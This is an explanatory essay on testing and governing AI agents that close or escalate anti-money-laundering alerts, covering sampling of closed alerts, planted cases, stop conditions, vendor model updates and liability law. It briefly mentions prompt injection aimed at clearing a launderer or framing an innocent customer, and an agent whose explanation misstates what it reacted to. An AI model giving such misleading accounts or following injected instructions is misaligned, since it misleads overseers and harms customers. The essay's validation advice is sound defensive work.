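The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes, though it doesn't cover agents. But a bank seldom learns who laundered money. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a simulator for laundering research, notes that news of a conviction rarely reaches the bank promptly, if at all. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) used real insurance claims that staff had labelled as laundering after limited investigation. Public court records showed no laundering prosecution in any of the reported cases.

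Banks learn least about the alerts they close. When an analyst escalates an alert, a second investigator looks at it and the police may too, but usually nobody looks again at an alert the analyst closed. Statisticians call this selective labels, because the decision being tested determines whether anyone records the outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares it to verification bias in medicine, where only patients who look ill get the definitive test, so nobody counts the ill patients whom doctors sent home.

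More data of the same kind may not help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when people always make the same decision about a type of case, the data can't show whether they were right. For example, if analysts have closed every alert on a florist, the bank's files contain no florists confirmed to be laundering money, even if some were.

A biased answer key can also make the worse agent look better. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5 percent of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and evasive schemes received one about half as often as standard schemes. Suppose 50 launderers use a crude scheme and 50 a subtle one, and the bank has identified 10 of the crude ones and 5 of the subtle ones. It tests two agents on those 15 cases:

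| | Crude schemes caught | Subtle schemes caught | Score on the 15 known cases | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 70% | 63% | 65% |

The bank would choose agent A, which misses more launderers.

### Substitutes for the truth

One substitute is blind review, in which several experts judge the same evidence independently, without seeing the agent's decision. If each expert is right 85 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right 94 percent of the time. Experts with similar training make similar mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Blind review can show whether closing Marta's alert was reasonable on the evidence, but it can't identify a launderer whose file looks innocent.

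The experts also need good evidence. In a test by the vendor Taktile (2026), the evidence that agents gathered scored 14.60 out of 20 on average, compared with 13.50 for human analysts. Experts who see only what an analyst found could therefore mark an agent down for using a relevant record that the analyst missed.

Confirmed criminal cases provide much stronger evidence of guilt, but they include only offenders who were caught. The cryptocurrency thefts that Fu and colleagues used can test whether an agent follows stolen money, but not whether it would notice a launderer among ordinary shopkeepers. The language model's training data may also include accounts of a famous case.

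Planted cases are fictional customers whose guilt or innocence the bank decides in advance. They are the only practical way to get hundreds of known launderers, along with innocent customers who look similar. But they contain only the schemes their writer thought of. *KONTOGRAPH*, whose author designed both the simulated crimes and the detector, acknowledges that the crimes may be easier to spot than real ones. Someone outside the agent's team should therefore write the cases. A second person should check the answers, because 21 faulty test customers were enough to reverse the safety result in Huyut's sanctions test.

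Later police interest is useful because it comes from outside the bank. If detectives ask about a customer two years after the agent closed an alert on them, the bank can reopen the file and check whether the agent missed anything. But an inquiry doesn't prove guilt, and its absence is only weak evidence of innocence. Police are also more likely to ask about people whom some bank has reported.

Reviewing activity that nobody investigated can reveal many suspicious transactions that were missed. U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its software produced, and it tested the caps by having investigators review activity just below the cut-off. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50 percent of the transactions reviewed had led to a suspicious activity report. Such a review finds activity that the bank should have reported, even if the customer was innocent.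 It can't find launderers whose activity doesn't look suspicious to the reviewers.

### How many closed alerts to check

In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, the agent closed 18,032 alerts, of which 50 concerned launderers. A random sample of 500 closed alerts would contain 1.4 launderers on average. The chance that it contains none is

$$\left(1-\frac{500}{18{,}032}\right)^{50} \approx 0.25$$

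The bank would have to sample about 1,050 alerts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one launderer, whom the reviewer would still have to recognise.

Suppose the bank checks 500 closed alerts and finds nothing wrong. It can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.6 percent of its closed alerts concern launderers. There could still be up to 108 such alerts. Since the agent escalated 450 launderers, it could be missing almost one in five of the launderers whose alerts it reviews.

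The bank should also be careful about which rate it quotes, because the agent was right about 99.7 percent of the alerts it closed but still missed 10 percent of the launderers whose alerts it reviewed.

To measure the miss rate directly, the bank needs cases where it knows the customer is guilty. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, an agent would get through $n$ such cases without a miss with probability $0.99^n$, which falls below 5 percent at 299 cases. So to show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the bank needs about 300 known launderers if the agent misses none, or 473 if it misses one. The closed alerts include only 50 launderers, so the bank has to plant most of its cases. The result then applies only to the kinds of laundering it planted.

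Banks can find more launderers with a sample of the same size by stratifying it, which means dividing the alerts into groups and checking a larger share of the riskier ones. Suppose 2,000 of the closed alerts involve unexplained transfers abroad, including 30 of the 50 launderers. The bank checks 400 alerts from this group and 100 from the other 16,032. It still reads 500 files, but it can now expect to include about six launderers, and the chance of including none falls from 25 percent to 0.1 percent.

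The bank then has to weight its findings to account for how much of each group it checked. Each launderer found in the risky group counts as five, because the bank checked a fifth of that group, and each one found among the rest counts as about 160. The bank still needs to check some of the rest, because it could be wrong about which alerts are risky. Dividing the alerts by number of counterparties or by the agent's stated confidence can also be useful.

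### Tests before launch

Before testing, the bank should write down what the agent will be allowed to do and which results would rule it out. It should also keep some cases sealed until the end. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) let software adjust a financial research agent to improve its accuracy. The agent gained 14 percentage points on the questions used for the adjustments, but only 1.5 points on sealed questions, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

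The tests can then run in this order:

1. Measure how many launderers the agent clears and how many innocent customers it escalates, and report both figures together. An agent can easily improve one at the expense of the other.
2. Test hard cases separately, including files with many counterparties, common names or missing records. A good average can hide failures on these.
3. Run every case several times, and report the worst run as well as the average.
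4. Run the name-change test for unequal treatment, on the names of people who pay the customer as well as the customer's own.
5. Test the agent against prompt injection, both to clear a guilty customer and to frame an innocent one.

Repeated runs matter because a single score depends partly on luck. Galeone and colleagues ran the same agent seven times on 18 questions without changing anything. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria, a range of 12 percentage points. An agent can also repeat the same mistake. This agent opened the wrong year's accounts for one company in six of the seven runs.

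Agreement between runs can also hide differences in how the agent reached its decision. Khatchadourian ran two models three times on each of 50 fictional compliance alerts and 50 data problems. On average, 94 to 95 percent of the runs on a case reached the most common decision for that case, but only 45 to 52 percent followed the most common sequence of searches and results. An agent could close Marta's alert in all three runs but look at her earlier Octobers in only one. The bank should check whether each run includes the searches its policy requires.

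### From parallel running to live use

After these tests, the agent can work on live alerts alongside staff without its decisions taking effect. Blind reviewers then examine the cases where the agent and staff disagree, and some where they agree, because both may be wrong.

Some large banks consider this step outdated. The Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* calls running old and new monitoring systems in parallel "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment". The group prefers tests on historical data, with experts rating a sample of the new alerts. It warns that a new system shouldn't have to copy an old one that produced poor reports. That is a fair point, so when the agent and staff disagree, reviewers should judge the disagreement instead of assuming that the staff were right.

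However, historical tests are less suitable for an agent that searches the web. If it reinvestigates a 2023 alert in 2026, it may find news that the customer was convicted in 2025, which no investigator could have known in 2023. A parallel run avoids this problem.

When the agent starts making real decisions, the bank should limit it to one narrow kind of alert and cap how many it can close each day. The bank can loosen these limits as results come in.

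The bank also needs stop conditions, which are results that automatically suspend the agent. For example, it could plant 20 guilty customers in the queue each week, remove them before anyone files a report, and stop the agent if it clears three or more. If the agent's normal miss rate is 2 percent, the rule would stop it by chance about once in 140 weeks. If the miss rate jumped to 15 percent, the rule would probably stop it within two weeks.

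Managers should agree on the stop conditions before launch, when they don't yet depend on the savings. After tests at U.S. Bank gave poor results, some employees wanted the bank to review more alerts. Instead, the bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps, which let it employ fewer investigators. A later review, covering mostly six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led it to file 1,528 late SARs on more than $318 million of suspicious activity.

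Finally, the bank should track what happens to customers after the agent escalates them: how many accounts the bank freezes or closes, for how long, and how many complaints the bank or an ombudsman upholds. Because of the secrecy around SARs, many mistakes will not show up in complaints, so the bank should also have someone reread a sample of the files behind account closures.

### When the model changes

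Validation applies only to the version the bank tested, and vendors can change an agent quickly. According to Bretton AI's changelog, its reviews of screening alerts "now run on an upgraded foundation", which probably means a new model or a redesigned system around the model. The upgrade applied to every screening alert, "with nothing to turn on". The company says the agent now automatically clears fewer alerts that need escalation, so the previous version must have wrongly cleared some, but the company doesn't say how many.

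An update to an agent's underlying model may well be an improvement, but it can also break something that used to work. *What ‘Bank-Grade’ Agentic AI Really Means*, by the vendor Bretton AI, calls for "regression testing whenever underlying foundation models change" to catch this. A vendor's tests can't show how the new version handles a particular bank's customers under that bank's policy, so the bank needs advance notice and a way to delay the update until it has run its own tests.

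An upgrade can lower the average error rate and still make a bank's safeguards less useful. Suppose a bank used Qwen, one of the models in Huyut's sanctions test, and added a program to catch cases where the model contradicted itself. If the bank then switched to Gemma, it would miss slightly fewer sanctioned people, but the program would no longer catch most of the misses, because Gemma usually erred by misjudging names.

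How much the bank has to retest depends on what changed:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Language model | Everything, including name changes and hidden instructions |
| Instructions or bank policy | The alerts that the change concerns, plus a random sample of others |
| Search tool or data source | Whether the agent still finds known records, and what it does when it finds none |
| Format of the write-up | Citations, figures and omitted explanations |

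The Wolfsberg Group suggests testing only the differences when a bank extends an approved model to another country or business line. That makes sense if only the data feed has changed. It doesn't work when the bank replaces the agent's language model, because that can change every judgement the agent makes.

The bank can start by running the old and new versions on the same alerts and having people read only the cases where the results differ. If the results differ on 2 percent of 20,480 alerts, that is about 410 files. Some of these differences will be due to chance, so the bank should also measure how often the old version's results change when it is run again on the same alerts. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the bank still needs its planted cases.

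### The cost for small banks

Running the tests costs far less than the staff time needed to establish the right answers. The agent that Galeone and colleagues tested cost about $1.76 a question, so running 300 cases five times each would cost around $2,600. If each planted case takes an hour to write and check, 300 cases would take 300 hours. Having three experts each review 200 real alerts, at ten minutes per alert, would add another 100 hours.

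An analyst at a small bank with 2,000 alerts a year could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 333 hours. Validating an agent to do this work would take longer, even before the agent's first update.

The Wolfsberg Group complains that overlapping reviews can delay a new monitoring model by months. It argues that an imperfect model may still be worth using if it finds crime that the bank would otherwise miss. This is a good argument for a system that adds alerts, because staff can discard the bad ones, but a much weaker one for an agent that closes alerts, since each mistake removes a case that an analyst would have read.

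Small banks could share the cost by writing planted cases together, as long as they keep the cases from vendors, who might otherwise tune their agents to pass. Each bank would still have to test the agent on some of its own alerts. A bank that can't afford this testing could have the agent collect records and draft notes, while its analysts decide whether to close each alert.

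## Who is legally responsible for the agent's decisions

Suppose Marta's bank buys its investigating agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model. The agent makes two mistakes. First, it escalates an alert on Marta, who is honest. An employee approves the draft SAR, and the bank files it and closes her shop's account. Second, the agent closes an alert on Daniel, a car wash owner who launders money for a gang of fraudsters, and nobody at the bank reads his file.

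The agent can't be liable for either mistake, because software is not a legal person and can't owe a duty or pay damages. Responsibility has to fall on the bank, its compliance officer, the vendor or the model's developer, and it falls differently for each kind of failure:

| Responsibility for | Who mainly bears it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the report on Marta | The bank | Criticism from examiners if the report is inaccurate |
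| Failing to report Daniel | The bank, and sometimes its compliance officer | A penalty, mostly if the failure is part of a pattern |
| The harm to Marta | In practice, often Marta herself | A complaint, with little chance of damages |
| The faulty agent | The vendor, towards the bank | Compensation up to the limit in the contract |

### The report on Marta and the missing one on Daniel

A bank can't pass its reporting duty to a vendor. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024) explains that the bank stays liable when it uses a vendor's AI tool, and that regulators expect compliance staff to decide whether to file a report. The bank also has to keep the report secret while the vendor's system handles it. It needs to know where the vendor stores the data, who can see it, and whether the vendor uses it to train models or serve other customers.

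Daniel's case is more dangerous for the bank because the US rule covers transactions that a bank "has reason to suspect", and the bank's own records gave it a reason. The bank can't defend itself by saying that the agent closed the alert. But examiners look mainly at how a bank makes decisions, so the bank would be in a fairly good position if it had tested the agent and regularly rechecked a sample of closed alerts. A written reason for closing Daniel's alert would help too, because without one the bank would struggle to reconstruct what went wrong. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* confirms, however, that US banks don't have to keep a written reason.

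The closest precedent is the case of U.S. Bank, which capped the number of alerts from its older monitoring software. FinCEN penalised the bank in 2018, and in 2020 it fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. Staff had warned the officer about the caps. A compliance officer who ignored similar warnings about an agent could expect the same treatment, but one who had approved a well-tested agent and responded to bad results would have a much better defence.

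Recent penalties also suggest that regulators care most about deliberate misconduct. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a $50 million penalty against Swedbank for withholding information from New York's regulator, and FinCEN's second penalty against UBS Financial Services, of $125 million, for wilful violations.

In the UK, it would be hard to say which employee had failed to report Daniel, because the offence of failing to disclose depends on what information a particular person received, and no employee received Daniel's file. The bank could still have broken its separate duty to keep adequate controls. Letting an agent close alerts on its own therefore shifts responsibility from individual investigators towards the bank and the managers who approved the agent.

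### Who pays for a faulty agent

Marta has no contract with the vendor and may never learn its name. US courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses, such as her lost takings and customers, from the maker of a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so Marta wouldn't recover her takings under it either.

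The bank can claim against the vendor under their contract. Suppose the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, $300,000, and the agent's mistakes lead to a $5 million penalty. The bank bears $4.7 million even if it wins its claim. The bank in this example has no contract with the developer of the language model, but if an update to the model caused the fault, the vendor might have a claim against the developer, depending on the contract between them.

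Liability therefore gives the bank a reason to worry about Daniel but hardly any to worry about Marta. This affects how strict the rules for testing agents should be, because the bank won't pay for many of the mistakes that testing would prevent.

### FinCEN's programme rule

US banks must run an anti-money-laundering programme, and in April 2026 FinCEN proposed changing how regulators judge these programmes. The comment period ended on 9 June, and a final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, according to K2 Integrity (2026). The rule was still a proposal in late October. Three other banking regulators made matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July.

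Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes between establishing a programme and implementing it. A bank could establish a sound plan for using its agent but fail to implement it, for example by not carrying out the rechecks in the plan.

Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. If a tired analyst had closed Daniel's alert, that would clearly be an isolated failure. An agent's mistake is harder to classify. If the agent closed the alert because it accepts any invoice for cleaning supplies, it will also close alerts on other launderers who send one, and the problem is systemic even though the bank has seen only one example. The bank would have to look for similar closed alerts before calling Daniel's isolated.

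The proposal would also stop examiners and auditors from substituting their own subjective judgement for a bank's reasonably designed programme, according to Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*. This should make it easier for a bank to defend using an agent, but the bank would still have to show that the choice was reasonable, which it can hardly do without test results.

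### US model-risk guidance leaves agents out

From 2011 the main US guidance on testing models was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2011-12. In 2021 the regulators issued a statement on applying it to anti-money-laundering systems, but the statement did not change any rules. They accepted that not every bank used such models for this work, and asked banks how they interpreted the guidance, according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators Reviewing Money Laundering Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

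On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it.

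As a result, the guidance covers the statistical model that Marta's bank uses to give her a risk score, but not the agent that reads her file and recommends reporting her, even though the agent is harder to test and has more influence on what happens to her.

The exclusion doesn't mean banks can leave agents untested. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's article, quotes the next sentence of the guidance, which tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. The regulators also said they would ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

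The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November, when it gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI following an executive order (OCC, 2026). The framework, which the OCC prepared with the help of AI, suggests that controls should get stronger as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, an agent that can close Daniel's alert on its own needs tighter control than one that only drafts Marta's report.

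Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's two kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Marta's report had a human in the loop, at least formally. Daniel's alert had none, and it had a human on the loop only if somebody was checking the agent's closed alerts closely enough to reopen his.

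Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards. It also makes clear that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

State agencies also supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners can use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Examiners can therefore ask about an agent even if the model-risk guidance doesn't cover it.

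### Meaningful human intervention in the EU

A similar idea will apply as binding law in the EU from July 2027. Article 76(5) of Regulation 2024/1624 lets banks use AI in decisions about customers, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in some of them. According to Huyut's summary, these are decisions to start, refuse or maintain a business relationship, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision.

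If Marta's bank were in the EU, a person would have to play a meaningful part in closing her account. The article doesn't set a minimum review time or list what a reviewer must read. Approving 200 drafts a day probably shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but supervisors or courts will have to decide what does.

It is less clear whether an agent may close Daniel's alert alone. The list doesn't name closing an alert, so a bank could argue that the agent may. A supervisor could reply that closing the alert is in effect a decision to keep Daniel as a customer. On the bank's reading, the article would protect honest customers from wrongly losing their accounts but do little to stop agents from clearing launderers.

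EU data-protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A court could apply the same reasoning to an agent's recommendations if staff almost always approve them. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An explanation that cites Marta's cash deposits when the agent actually reacted to the smuggler's name would not meet that standard.

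The EU's AI Act probably adds few requirements for these agents. Its strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes judging whether people are creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but it doesn't name banks' money-laundering checks. An agent could still fall under these duties if the bank also used its findings to decide who gets a loan. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

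The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will influence how strictly banks have to interpret the 2024 regulation. It began work in 2025 and is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest cross-border institutions directly from 2028. National supervisors will continue to supervise the others, but AMLA drafts common standards and coordinates their work.

### bunq v De Nederlandsche Bank

The best-known European court case on automated money-laundering checks began when the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, objected to the methods of the digital bank bunq. Bunq relied more on customer data and automated monitoring of customers' activity, and did not ask every new customer why they wanted an account. In October 2022 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled largely in bunq's favour on this point. The law required banks to find out certain things but left them some freedom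 in how to do it, and the central bank had not shown that bunq's method fell short. The tribunal agreed with the central bank on other matters, including bunq's checks on the wealth of some politically exposed customers.

The ruling helps a bank that wants to use an agent, because a supervisor can't reject a method merely for being unconventional. But the case came before banks used language-model agents, and it concerned how a bank gets to know its customers. It did not decide whether software may close an alert like Daniel's without a person involved. The bank also remains responsible when the method it chooses fails.

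### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK has mostly applied existing rules to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority has said it doesn't plan rules specific to AI and will rely on firms' general duties and the personal accountability of senior managers. The Bank of England's model-risk principles, in force since 2024, cover AI models, but only at banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets firms make more decisions without human involvement, as long as they inform the customer and let them contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

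Singapore has addressed agents more directly. In November 2025 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The guidelines expressly cover generative AI and agents.

### Explaining a decision without revealing a report

A right to an explanation seems to conflict with the ban on telling customers about suspicion reports. The EU regulation exempts these reports from the right, so a customer could challenge a closed account but not the report. In the US, the September 2026 statement from FinCEN and the banking regulators makes explanations possible because it lets banks discuss facts such as transaction dates, amounts and parties with customers and other banks.

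Marta's bank could therefore write, "We are closing your account because we could not establish why you sent $12,500 to a person abroad," and she could reply with the seamstress's invoices. The bank could not tell her that it is closing the account because it has now reported her twice.

That second letter might be the honest one, though. If the bank's policy is to close accounts after two reports, then the number of reports is the reason, and any explanation that leaves it out misrepresents the decision. The bank can avoid this by using a second report only to prompt a committee review, and having the committee base its decision on the transactions. Then the bank can give Marta the true reason without revealing that a report exists.

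The letter would also be safer if the agent that drafts it never sees the suspicious activity report (SAR). An agent that has read the SAR could easily reveal that it exists by copying a phrase from it or mentioning the filing date. Somebody should then compare the letter with the bank's internal record of the closure, because the two are written separately and can give different reasons.

Some conflict remains, because an explanation that helps Marta would also help Daniel. A bank could name the payment without saying how it noticed it, but Daniel would still learn something. Review by an outsider such as the UK's ombudsman reduces this problem. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company can similarly give its trade secrets to a court or regulator, which weighs them against the person's right to know.

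### Whether the rules should be stricter

Supporters of stricter rules object that US regulators withdrew the old guidance without replacing it for agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that banks now have to sort out many of the problems themselves. It cites a 978 percent rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but 2021 had so few of these lawsuits that the percentage means little. A group of state attorneys general has asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal regulators (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

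The opposite worry is that heavy validation rules keep banks using worse tools. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an American Banker opinion article, says that the old guidance was about the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, argues that compliance, not performance, limits AI fraud detection at US banks, and cites a survey in which over 60 percent of institutions called regulatory compliance their main barrier.

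This evidence is fairly weak. Banks have an interest in blaming regulation, and Uddin relies on the 2011 guidance, which regulators have since withdrawn. Uddin's best model has an F1 score of 0.64, which means many wrong flags or missed frauds, so poor performance is still part of the problem. Even the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for banks and wanted regulators to clarify the old guidance, called it "an effective foundation" for managing model risk.

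Still, keeping an old tool can hurt people. In Huyut's sanctions test, the simple date rule escalated almost 300 more innocent customers than the best model did, though the model missed a few sanctioned people and the rule, when scored correctly, missed none. A bank that keeps its rule to save the cost of validating a model can't know whether that trade-off is acceptable without running the kind of test it wants to avoid.

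Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes the middle position that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure these systems are safe. This may well be enough for missed launderers, since the bank already faces penalties and examiners already look for such failures. The argument is less convincing for honest customers like Marta. She can't sue over the report, the vendor owes her nothing, and existing examinations concentrate on whether banks catch criminals. If regulators add only one binding duty, it should probably be to measure how often an agent wrongly escalates honest customers and what happens to them afterwards. The duty could be much lighter for an agent that only drafts than for one whose findings lead to closed accounts.
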